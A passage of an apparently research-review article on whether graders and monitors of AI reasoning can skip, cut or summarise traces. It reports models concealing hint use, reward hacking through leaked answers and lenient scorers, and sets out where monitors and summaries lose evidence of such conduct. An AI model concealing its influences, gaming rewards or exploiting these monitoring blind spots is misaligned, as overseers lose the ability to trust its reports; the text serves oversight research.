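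The 31.6% figure probably doesn't carry over to large models. Of the 750 invalid traces behind right answers on the hardest problems, 352 broke the required format so badly that the program couldn't parse them. A simple format check would catch these without judging the reasoning. In another 377, a step used the wrong inputs. Often the mistake had no effect because the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or because a later step multiplied the result by zero. Both are unusually common in iGSM, where numbers wrap round to zero after 22, so a quantity can take only 23 values.

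Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on damaged traces, in which the words and symbols in the first tenth of the sentences were shuffled. The model trained on intact traces solved 83.3% of the 20-operation problems. The model trained on damaged traces solved 83.9%, but none of its traces passed the program's check. A grader who checked only the final answers would have rated the two models about equally.

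### What an answer reveals about behaviour

Errors in reasoning tend to make the final answer wrong, so a grader can often detect them from the answer alone. This may not work for misbehaviour, because a model that cheats well produces exactly the answer the grader is looking for.

Across 24 test environments, OpenAI compared monitors that read a model's reasoning trace with monitors that saw only the same model's actions and final output. On a score that counts both recall and false alarms, the monitors that read the trace did substantially better in almost every setting. Actions can include tool calls, so the monitors without the trace often saw more than the final answer.

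For one model, o4-mini, OpenAI tested monitors that could read only the reasoning trace, only the actions and answer, or all of the model's messages. It also varied how much reasoning the monitors did. Extra reasoning helped more when monitors could read the trace, so it did not make up for leaving the trace out.

OpenAI also tried asking models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. This helped the monitors, but it helped less when they saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

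The same tests showed that models are easier to monitor when they think for longer. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could come close to the capability of a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, though this took more computing power.

This comparison doesn't show whether a grader needs every passage of a long trace, because OpenAI compared traces produced at different levels of reasoning effort instead of removing parts of the same trace. A model that writes more has more opportunities to mention what the monitor is meant to detect, and one clear mention may be enough.

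Suppose, for illustration, that each passage has an independent 5% chance of revealing that the model used a hint. The chance of at least one such remark is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

where n is the number of passages. This gives 40% for a trace of 10 passages and 92% for one of 50. The longer trace is much easier to monitor, yet on average only two or three of its 50 passages contain the remark. The other passages could be dispensable for this purpose, though a grader doesn't know in advance which ones they are. Finding out how much of a trace a monitor needs would require giving it different parts of the same trace.

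*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares traces and answers from the same response. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly stolen answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint.

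| Hint words in the trace | Hint words in the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The 55.4% is a share of all cases in which a model gave the hinted answer. The trace contained hint words in 9,222 of these cases, and the answer omitted them in 63.1% of those 9,222. Someone reading only the answers would have found hint words in about a third of all cases, compared with 88% for someone reading only the traces. Reading both would have found just 48 more cases than reading the traces alone.

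The share of cases with hint words only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B used no hint words in its 819 answers. The answer was often a single letter, which left no room to mention a hint, so the omission isn't necessarily concealment. But a grader who sees only the letter can't tell how the model reached it.

Longer answers can be more misleading. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained a reason for one option, but its visible answer chose the option in the hint and supported it with a physiological explanation that was not in the trace.

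Young's keyword search is a rough measure. It misses paraphrases, and some of its keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", could easily occur in a long trace for unrelated reasons. A model may also have chosen the hinted option without being influenced by the hint. About 6.5% of responses hit a length limit, which may have cut off some answers. Young estimates this changed the overall share by at most about 3 points.

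All 10,506 of these answers were wrong, because Young selected cases where the model had followed a misleading hint. A grader with the answer key would have marked them all wrong without learning why. If the hints had pointed to the right answers, as the leaked key did in the invented 200-step trace, the same grader would have passed them all.

### When an answer check is enough

Someone who has a reliable answer key and only wants to know whether the answer is right can still skip the reasoning, as when a researcher compares how many problems two models solve. Reading the reasoning could even make the result worse, since the eight physics graders flagged about a third of sound solutions when they had no reference answer.

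Reliable answer keys are harder to find than one might expect. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. They had to correct the key for 14 of the 79 questions they used. Comparing an answer with the key can also take judgement, for example when a model rounds a number or writes a formula in a different form. The physicists and the debating models still agreed on whether the answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions both labelled.

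A right answer can also be indirect evidence of sound reasoning if it is hard to guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, models very rarely paired a right answer with bad reasoning or a wrong answer with good reasoning, and attributes this to the large number of possible answers. When the models instead had to choose the better of two responses, where a guess is right half the time, they often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique.

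The MATH-500 result is consistent with the small number of load-bearing errors in the physics solutions. But it may be somewhat optimistic, because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning by comparing it with reference solutions, and Yeadon and colleagues' swapped certificates show that a model readily accepts reasoning that ends in the expected answer.

Even a grader who cares about the reasoning can use an answer check to decide what to read. In the physics set, it would have flagged 83 faulty solutions and left 154 to read, 24 of them also faulty. Skipping the 83 saves about a third of the reading, provided the grader doesn't need to know where their errors are. The remaining solutions are also the hardest to judge. On them, the eight graders averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it, not far above chance. The choice of grader made more difference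 than access to the reference answer. Across the full set of solutions, several of the stronger models did better without it than weaker models did with it.

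## What does a grader miss if it stops reading at the first answer?

A grader who wants to see some of the reasoning as well as the answer can read the trace up to the first candidate answer. This is a natural place to stop because the model has usually done the work behind that answer by then. On mathematics problems, the grader skips roughly 15% to 41% of the tokens. Four kinds of event in the skipped text could change the grade.

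A grader that stops reading at the first answer can miss a correction, in which the model replaces a wrong answer with a right one, or a loss, in which it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. It can also miss two events that leave the answer unchanged. In a repair, the model fixes an error in its earlier reasoning. In a late remark, it reveals its motive or method, as when it mentions the answer key at step 170 of the invented trace. A late remark may have no visible effect on what the model does. Korbak and colleagues point out that a trace can give early signs of a model's goals even if the model takes no misaligned action.

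| Late event | Likely mistake of a grader who stops at the first answer | Does the final answer expose the event? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Marks the answer wrong | Yes, because it differs from the first candidate |
| Loss | Marks the answer right | Yes, because it differs from the first candidate |
| Repair | Treats the error as still standing | No |
| Late remark | Sees nothing suspicious | Only if the model repeats the remark there |

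A grader who stops early should always read the final answer too, since this takes almost no extra effort. If it differs from the first answer, the model changed its answer after the cut, but without a reference answer the grader can't tell whether the model fixed a wrong answer or abandoned a right one. Even if the two answers match, the unread text between them could contain a repair or a remark. Models often leave such remarks out of the final answer, as Young found with misleading hints, though Young counted hint words anywhere in the trace, not just after the first answer.

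Missing a later fix matters only under some grading rules. Yeadon and colleagues told their annotators to mark the earliest false claim even if the model later fixed it, so a fix after the grader stops reading wouldn't change the result. But a grader judging whether the finished argument is sound would wrongly fail the same solution if it stopped before the fix. In a pilot study for the physics experiment, annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning.

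### A batch of 10,000 traces

Kang and colleagues' models gained 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy between the first candidate and the final answer. In a batch of 10,000 traces, that is a net gain of 140 to 350 right answers. The number of traces whose answer changed between right and wrong can be much larger, because losses cancel out corrections:

net gain = corrections − losses

changed traces = corrections + losses = net gain + 2 × losses

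If no trace lost a right answer, 140 to 350 traces changed. Each loss adds two traces to that total, the loss itself and the extra correction needed to keep the net gain the same.

| Losses | Corrections | Changed traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140–350 | 140–350 |
| 100 | 240–450 | 340–550 |
| 340 | 480–690 | 820–1,030 |

The loss rate in the last row comes from *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026). In 100 of 2,936 traces (3.4%), a small reasoning model had a right answer early on but finished with a wrong one. The researchers interrupted the model to get its early answers, so it may never have written some of them in its trace. They also used a different model from most of those in Kang and colleagues' study. The 340 losses are therefore an illustration, not an estimate for Kang and colleagues' traces.

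A grader could read past the first answer only when it differs from the final one. Even with 1,030 traces that change answers, this would add back about a tenth of the skipped text, so a saving of 41% would fall to about 37%. The true saving would be somewhat smaller, because some models switch from one wrong answer to another, and traces that change answers probably have longer endings than average.

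This leaves roughly 9,000 traces with matching answers, and the accuracy figures don't measure how many of them contain repairs or remarks. If one trace in 1,000 mentions a leaked key, and half of these mentions come after the first candidate, the grader would miss five of the ten mentions, and the accuracy measured at the cut would not reflect this.

### Why a steady forecast doesn't make the rest harmless

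A grader might watch a running score instead of comparing answers, and stop when the score levels off. Developers often train process reward models to produce such scores by continuing a partial trace several times and counting how many continuations end correctly. The resulting score predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Zhou, Rong and Lin show mathematically that even a perfect prediction of this kind can't reveal whether further reasoning helps or hurts.

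Their argument compares two probabilities at the same point t of a trace:

- π_t, the probability that the answer is right if the model has to stop and answer now
- Φ_t, the probability that the answer will be right if the model continues to the end

They call π_t the commitment and Φ_t the verdict, but this "verdict" is a forecast about the model and has nothing to do with a grader's judgement. The accuracy gained by stopping is the difference between the two:

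gain from stopping at t = π_t − Φ_t

Two traces can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly even though continuing hurts one and helps the other. If the current answer in the first has a 75% chance of being right, continuing lowers that chance by 25 percentage points on average. If the current answer in the second has a 25% chance, continuing raises it by 25 points. The forecast of ending correctly is 50% for both, and it can stay there until the last step.

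A perfect forecast already takes into account whatever the model is likely to do next. If someone could predict that the forecast would be lower after the next paragraph, they should lower it now. In mathematical terms, Φ is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value:

E(Φ_{t+1} | trace up to t) = Φ_t

This holds whether the remaining reasoning improves the answer or ruins it. So if a process reward model's score levels off after the first answer, a grader can't conclude from that alone that the rest of the trace is harmless. They would also need to know π_t at the same point.

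Zhou and colleagues measured the gap on MATH-500 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Every 512 tokens, they copied the unfinished trace and forced an answer from the copy, leaving the original to continue undisturbed. In 379 traces, a forced answer was right within the first 2,048 tokens. They then had the model continue each of these traces four times from the first point where the forced answer was right.

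The continuations ended with a right answer 3.6 percentage points less often than the forced answers did (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer, and at 13, at least two lost it. The losses also clustered by problem. When the researchers generated eight new traces for each of 367 problems, the ten worst problems produced 40% of the traces that went from right to wrong. Someone who checks a small sample of problems could easily miss those ten and conclude that losses almost never happen.

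In another test, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction at 90 of these points, telling the model that it had made an error and that the answer should be a particular wrong number. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right only 32.2% of the time. When it continued reasoning, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. A grader that stopped just after the false correction would usually have been wrong about how the trace ended.

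These experiments cover only mathematics and models with up to 8 billion parameters. The number of losses also depends on how often researchers ask for an answer. In one set of 240 traces, they found five losses when they asked every 512 tokens and seven when they asked every 256.

### Cutting at a fixed length, or keeping only the end

A grader that stops after a fixed number of tokens doesn't have to search for candidate answers, but whether it reaches one depends on how hard the problem is. In Kang and colleagues' data, the first candidate came after about 2,300 tokens on MATH-500 and about 11,000 on AIME 2025. A grader that reads 4,000 tokens would typically reach an answer on MATH-500 but stop well before one on AIME.

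In Zhou and colleagues' results, easy problems finish early and usually correctly, so the traces still running are increasingly those on hard problems. Accuracy among these traces therefore falls after about 2,000 tokens, even though longer reasoning can improve answers. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the researchers compared the same traces at successive lengths. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the changes added up to a gain of 8.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. A grader that stops at 2,048 tokens reads the short traces in full and misses text mainly from traces in which the model is still improving its answer. The smaller model's estimated gain between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens was 7.9 points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a decline.

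A grader that reads only the end of a trace, by contrast, sees the final answer and any late remark in the passage it keeps. It may also see a repair, but perhaps not the original error. If the argument went wrong early and the model never noticed, the grader probably won't find the cause. In a mathematics trace, much of what it reads will be confirmatory rounds.

### Can hiding the later text improve a judgement?

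Leaving out text has only done harm so far, but there is also a case for hiding the ending, because a grader who knows how a trace ends may judge the earlier steps differently.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, tested this on agents that search a code repository for the files relevant to a reported issue. They asked a language model to pick the step responsible for the outcome, using the same model and instructions each time and changing only whether it could see the steps after the one it was scoring. When it could see them, its choice moved later in 59 of 70 episodes, stayed the same in 10 and moved earlier in one. The average shift was 54% of the episode's length. Two other judge models showed a similar shift on a subset of 23 episodes.

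When the original judge saw the whole episode, 90% of the steps it chose opened or revealed one of the right files, compared with 41% of all steps. It also tended to choose the later ones among them. Seeing the agent find the right file may make that step look more important than the earlier decisions that led to it.

He and colleagues showed that later text changes the judge's choice, but not which choice was better. They tried to measure the real effect of individual steps by restarting the agent eight times from each of 190 points, but none of the estimated effects was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

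Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions do have a marked first error for comparison. A step is true or false regardless of what the model writes afterwards, so a perfect grader could find the first false step without reading ahead. The researchers showed eight graders each solution one step at a time, hiding later steps, and asked at each step whether it introduced the first error. A solution counted as flagged if the grader objected to any step.

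| Average over eight graders, no reference answer | Whole solution | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Named the first false step | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| Missed the error | 38.3% | 42.2% |

Hiding the later steps made the graders slightly worse on all three measures. Graders may notice some errors only when they lead to an implausible result. Yeadon and colleagues also suggest that graders use the conclusion as a clue instead of checking each step independently.

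Judging every step separately also gives a grader more chances to raise a false alarm. If each sound step has an independent 0.3% chance of a false alarm, the grader has a 3.5% chance of raising at least one on a sound 12-step solution and a 45% chance on a sound 200-step trace. The 3.5% figure is close to the result for Fable 5, the most cautious grader, which wrongly flagged 3.3% of the sound solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly flagged about 82%.

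In these short solutions, however, the drop in accuracy seems to come mainly from missed errors rather than false alarms, because the averages in the table imply a false-alarm rate of about 35% under both conditions. The experiment also gave graders the solution in pieces and had them make many decisions instead of one, so Yeadon and colleagues don't treat the result as a measurement of how much hiding the ending lowers accuracy.

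Grading this way doesn't save any reading either. A grader who rereads from the beginning at each step of a 12-step solution reads 78 steps in total.

A grader could instead record a judgement before seeing the ending and revise it afterwards. Yeadon and colleagues tested a similar procedure, but withheld the reference answer rather than the ending. Graders who first judged the whole solution and then saw the reference answer named the first false step in 41.8% of faulty solutions, compared with 37.9% for graders who had the answer from the start.

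### Cutting a trace to look for a shortcut

Cutting a trace short can also test whether a model is reward hacking, which means earning its reward through a flaw in the task or the scoring. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this, called TRACE, in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* They reason that a shortcut usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that uses one should be able to earn the reward after only a small part of its trace, even if the full trace looks like honest work.

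TRACE cuts a finished trace at several percentages of its length and makes the model answer at each cut. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers per cut and took the share that earned the reward. For code, they generally took one program and calculated the share of tests it passed. If R(x) is the average reward when the model keeps a fraction x of its trace, the TRACE score is the area under that curve:

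TRACE score = ∫₀¹ R(x) dx

A model that earns the full reward from the 10% mark onwards, and nothing before it, scores 0.9, while one that needs 90% of its reasoning scores 0.1. The method flags a response that scores above the same model's average from before reinforcement learning. This comparison is necessary because models also settle on an answer early when questions are easy, as Boppana and colleagues found for tests of recall.

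Wang and colleagues trained models in environments with deliberate loopholes. In some mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared at the start of the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In others, the scoring program accepted any negative number. To check whether a model had used the leaked answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and counted the response as hacking if the model then failed.

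They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1.0 on mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the traces levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1. The monitors were Qwen2.5 models, which are now old, and larger monitors did better than smaller ones, so the gap could well be smaller with a current model.

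Some traces contain late events that a human reader could notice. In one, the model counted the irregular triangles formed by the corners of a cube and got −20. It wrote that this was impossible, then, after a "re-evaluation", gave the answer as 24, the leaked number. A grader that stopped at −20 would have seen a failed attempt and missed the unexplained switch. Models trained with the negative-number loophole sometimes derived a positive answer and put a minus sign in front of it at the end. Comparing the first answer with the final one would reveal that change.

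Wang and colleagues also used TRACE scores to look for unknown loopholes. They split responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. It identified the leaked problem numbers. But they had already told the model in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning, so this is weak evidence that the method can find a loophole nobody suspects.

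TRACE did less well in later tests by Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), reported in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. On models at several stages of training, it reached an F1 of about 0.6 on code and on multiple-choice logic questions. On mathematics, it reached at most 0.53 early in training. Their own method, which groups traces by how the model's parameters would change to make each trace more likely, scored about 0.8 on code and logic, with extra help from a language model that labelled 16 examples from each group. Multiple-choice questions are difficult for TRACE because a model can guess the answer without using a loophole or reasoning much.

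TRACE needs a way to score the answers at each cut. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, avoided this by comparing each forced answer with the model's final answer. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model 50 school-level word problems, once normally and once with the correct answer as a hint. They recorded the earliest cut at which at least four of five forced answers matched the final one. The median cut was 73% of the way through the trace without the hint and 3% with it.

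That contrast is less informative than it looks, because the hint was still in the prompt when the researchers forced the answers. The model could have copied the hint wherever they cut the reasoning, whether or not its original reasoning had used it. TRACE's tests are stronger here because Wang and colleagues gave the same prompts to models trained without the loophole, and those models still needed most of their reasoning to earn the reward.

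Under both methods, early commitment is a reason for suspicion, whereas a grader trying to save time would take it as a reason to stop reading. Both methods also require the complete trace and access to the model that wrote it. Shen and colleagues cut a trace every 30 tokens and forced five answers at each cut, which would take more than 1,600 short runs for a trace of 10,000 tokens. They suggest testing a few early cuts first and adding later ones only if the result is unclear.

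## Can a summary stand in for the full trace?

A grader who cuts a trace loses everything beyond the cut. A summary covers the whole trace in fewer words, so it could keep both an early mistake and a late remark. There are three kinds of summary. In a self-summary, the model that did the reasoning describes it afterwards. In a second-hand summary, another model reads the trace and describes it. An extract consists of sentences copied word for word from the trace.

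All three can mislead a grader about the invented 200-step trace. That trace has a false lemma at step 40, a first answer at step 100, and a remark about an answer key at step 170, during the fourth round of checking. Suppose also that the lemma is stated for all integers but holds only for positive ones, and that at step 41 the model adds that it isn't sure the lemma covers every case.

| Kind of summary | Possible text | What the grader doesn't learn |
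|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | "I proved a lemma, derived the answer from it and confirmed the result five times." | What the lemma claimed, the doubt, the key |
| Second-hand summary | "The model shows that the property holds for positive integers, derives the answer and checks it." | That the lemma was false as stated, the doubt, the key |
| Extract | Steps 40, 100 and 200, word for word | The doubt, the key |

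Only the extract is certain to keep the lemma in its false form, provided it includes step 40. Its weakness is that someone has to choose which sentences to include, the same problem a grader faces when choosing which passages to read.

### How the remark gets lost

The proof doesn't depend on the remark about the key, so a summariser that keeps only what supports the answer will drop it. Summaries can also lose much more. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared a small sample of displayed summaries with the underlying reasoning and found one that covered only the formatting of the answer and contained no mathematics.

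A self-summary has a further weakness, because models don't reliably report what influenced them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting artificial snippets of reasoning into the traces of three models. Across 45,000 samples, hints in the snippets reliably changed the models' answers, but the models systematically concealed this when asked directly. A general request for a summary would probably reveal even less. Young's comparison of traces with visible answers is consistent with this.

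The instructions also affect what a summary keeps. *R3* (2025), a project that trains reward models, has a reasoning model shorten its own trace by removing redundant loops while preserving the trace's tone and progression. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) uses a prompt that limits the summary of each segment to its main conclusion. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) turns traces into notes for later use. One of its prompts allows at most seven steps and excludes failed attempts, while another restricts the notes to mistakes and misleading lines of thought.

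The table shows what these instructions would probably do to the invented trace.

| Instruction | False lemma | Remark about the key | Doubt at step 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove redundant loops, keep the progression | Kept | Removed with the fourth round of checking | Probably kept |
| Give each segment's main conclusion | Kept as an established result | Dropped | Dropped |
| At most seven steps, no failed attempts | Kept as an established result | Dropped | Dropped |
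| Report only mistakes and misleading paths | Reported if the summariser notices the error | Perhaps reported | Perhaps reported |

None of these prompts was meant for auditing, so their designers would not count dropping the remark as an error. Checking the quality of the text may not reveal the omission either. Five annotators reviewed about 2% of one *R3* dataset and gave its traces average scores of 2.9 out of 3 for factual correctness and 2.8 for logical coherence. A shortened version of the invented trace could be coherent without mentioning the key.

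### When a summary repairs the reasoning

The second-hand summary in the example hides the error by correcting it. A competent summariser may replace a misstated lemma with the correct version, or add a missing step because the conclusion obviously needs one. The grader then approves an argument that the original model never made.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a model that had to count 198 items. It gave up its tally at 93, wrote that it had no precise way to check, and said it would "settle on 198", which was the right number. A summary saying that the model counted the items and got 198 would sound reasonable but be false.

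In that work, a reader could not derive the model's numeric answer from the visible reasoning in 434 of 697 traces with wrong answers. Some of these traces contained no arithmetic, and others contradicted the answer that followed. A summariser that tries to write a coherent account of such a trace has to invent the link between the reasoning and the answer.

A summariser that repairs faulty reasoning hides more faults when right answers often come with bad reasoning, as they did on the hardest word problems Puduppully and colleagues tested. Doubling the length of training did not change that pattern. If the summariser tidied up every solution that ended correctly, a grader reading only the summaries could not find these cases.

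### Lost order and lost doubts

A summary can list events accurately and still mislead a grader about their order. Suppose a summary of the invented trace says, "The model found an answer key, solved the problem and checked its result." Every part of this is true, but it suggests that the model had the key before it solved the problem. The remark at step 170 doesn't establish when the model found the key, and the grader would need the original wording to know that.

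Doubts also show a grader where to look. A grader who reads at step 41 that the model isn't sure about its lemma will probably go back to step 40. Repetition can do the same, but a summariser would normally remove it. The users Chen and colleagues surveyed wanted shorter formats, but with the key assumptions and turning points highlighted.

Leaving a trace's doubts out of its summary probably also makes readers more trusting. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed people AI rationales while they checked factual claims. Signs of certainty in a rationale increased people's trust, confidence in their decisions and willingness to take the AI's advice, while signs of uncertainty reduced all three. How the interface presented the rationale made no significant difference.

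Readers can't easily tell what a summary has lost, because a clear account seems faithful whether or not it matches the original. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated traces from DeepSeek-R1 lowest for predictability, comprehensibility and faithfulness. They found summaries of the same traces easier to understand and thought them more faithful.

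### Do people judge better with a summary?

A summariser that sees only the trace can't add information about what the trace contains. But people get tired and lose track of long arguments, so they might still do better with a summary. Two experiments from 2026 compared answers alone, full traces and summaries.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people use an AI assistant to solve ten logical reasoning problems like those on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group saw only the assistant's answers, another saw a full trace before each answer, and the third saw a summary together with each answer. Participants rated their confidence after each problem and estimated their total score at the end.

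| Average per participant | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Own estimate of that number | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Minutes to complete the study | 43 | 51 | 59 |

The group that saw summaries solved about as many problems as the group that saw only answers, but trusted the AI significantly more. Both groups used GPT-5, so this is a fairly clean comparison.

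The full-trace group did significantly worse than both other groups, but the length of the traces may not be the reason. GPT-5 doesn't show its full reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. They chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, with five right answers out of ten. The traces may still have differed in quality as well as length. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer.

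The confidence ratings are closer to grading, because they show whether people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues calculated how often a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The averages were 58.6% with answers only, 56.2% with full traces and 58.7% with summaries, and the differences were not significant. Participants had little ability to recognise their own mistakes in any of the formats.

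People also used summaries and full traces somewhat differently. About 29% of the summary group described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's, against 21% of the full-trace group. Some people with full traces found them too long and asked the chatbot for a shorter version. Summaries did not save time overall, though the study time includes questionnaires and any further conversation with the chatbot.

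In the other experiment, from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants judged the AI's answers instead of solving the problems themselves. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems were difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Before seeing an answer, they said how well they knew the problem. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries.

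| Share of correct judgements | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 53.8% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 79.2% | 63.6% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 51.8% | 61.7% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% |

People who already knew the answer did well with a summary and seemed to do worse with a full trace. Those who thought they might solve the problem did better with the full trace. Perhaps knowledgeable readers can fill in what a summary leaves out, while less certain readers need the details. But each condition had only 25 people and 200 judgements, so a gap of nearly ten percentage points between two conditions could easily be chance, and the figures by familiarity are even less certain.

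Palod and colleagues measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, at 47.3% when people saw only the answer, 43.6% with a summary and 41.9% with the full trace. Measured against showing only the answer, these figures don't support their conclusion that traces and summaries can give people false trust. People accepted more of the right answers with full traces (75.0%) than with the answer alone (60.4%), but accepted about 54% of the wrong ones in both cases.

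The helpfulness ratings are better evidence that explanations can persuade people without helping them judge more accurately. When people found a summary helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 77.3% of the time, compared with 25.0% when they did not. Their judgements were about equally accurate in both cases, at 57.0% and 58.3%.

Another group saw arguments both for and against the AI's answer. They accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, and their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with full traces. A summariser could similarly list a trace's weak points as well as its main steps, but in the experiment another model wrote the arguments independently of the trace.

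Nobody in either experiment had to find a false step or a suspicious remark, so a reader could judge every answer correctly and still miss the key at step 170.

### Good enough to answer from

A model can often answer a question just as well from a very short text as from a full trace. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) tested this with questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They had a model write a trace, then changed it before the model gave its final answer, leaving the source paragraphs in the prompt.

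For two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line of the trace left accuracy within 2.0 percentage points of accuracy with the full trace. Removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. The researchers also replaced the trace with an extract of the same length containing the facts needed for the answer. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 points on one question set, HotpotQA, and rose by 2.2 to 2.7 points on the other, MuSiQue.

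The researchers took the extract's sentences from the source paragraphs, not from the trace, using annotations that marked the relevant facts. The extract therefore contained no record of the model's reasoning. If the model had misread a paragraph, a faithful summary would have kept the mistake, but the extract would have supplied the correct fact and could have turned a wrong answer into a right one.

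How well a summary helps a model answer is therefore a poor test of whether it can be used for grading. In the invented trace, one sentence stating the answer would be enough for a model that needs the result, but a grader would learn nothing from it about the lemma or the key.

A conclusion in a summary could also affect how a model reads everything else. Li, Shi and Li replaced the correct answer in some traces with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Across four Qwen3 models, 39.9% to 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong, even though the models still had all the evidence.

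In another test, Qwen3-14B received a trace whose conclusion contradicted the source text. When the model continued from the trace, its answer agreed with the source only 14.1% of the time. Telling it to check the trace and follow the source if the two disagreed did not help, and agreement was 12.9%. Agreement rose to 86.6% when the model reasoned from scratch and the old trace was presented as notes that might be wrong.

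These models were answering questions, so the percentages don't apply directly to graders. But they suggest that telling a model grader to check a summary against the original problem may not be enough. The grader may need to work through the problem again, which would offset some of the effort the summary saves.

### Summaries of summaries

Some monitoring systems cover too many interactions for people to review even one summary of each. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic summarised the summaries to monitor a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. OpenAI had already applied the same idea to whole books in 2021.

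Anthropic's system first summarises each interaction, which consists of a prompt and the model's output. This can reduce hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used.

A model then reads up to hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report describes possible harms and cites representative interactions. The system also assigns a level of harm, which determines what people review. Reviewers can follow the citations back to the original text and take action against a user if they confirm a violation.

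Summarising in two stages can reveal things that a single interaction doesn't show. A request to click a button on a website may be an ordinary software test or part of a click farm generating fake clicks to defraud advertisers, and only the pattern across many requests shows which. The summariser is also told to report clearly harmful behaviour that isn't on its list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives although nobody had specified that case. Because this summariser is itself a monitor, it is much more likely to keep a suspicious remark than a summariser that has to describe a proof.

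Each stage can still lose something. If the first keeps a decisive remark with probability a, and the second keeps it with probability b once it has reached that stage, the chance that it appears in the final report is

a × b

If each of the two stages kept 90% of such remarks, 81% would reach the report. The second stage could easily keep fewer, because the report has limited room and must also cover hundreds of other interactions. The citations help reviewers check what the report mentions, but don't help them find what it omits.

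Anthropic's staff compared a sample of first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred and 98% sufficiently complete, which allowed for minor omissions. These are good results, especially for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. But the originals were interactions with users, not long reasoning traces.

A high average for completeness is also weak evidence that summaries capture rare events. Suppose 10,000 interactions include ten with a decisive remark. If 98% of the summaries are sufficiently complete, 200 are not. Those 200 could omit all ten remarks or none of them, so recall for the remarks could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

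Sumers and colleagues found it harder to check the second-stage reports, which draw more abstract conclusions. Reviewers first read a report and, if they agreed that it suggested a violation, read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This is a sensible way to confirm a suspected violation, and the team found the reports highly reliable. But if a report had left out the harmful behaviour and looked innocent, reviewers would have had no reason to read the original interactions.

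## Can a grader read only a sample or a selection of passages?

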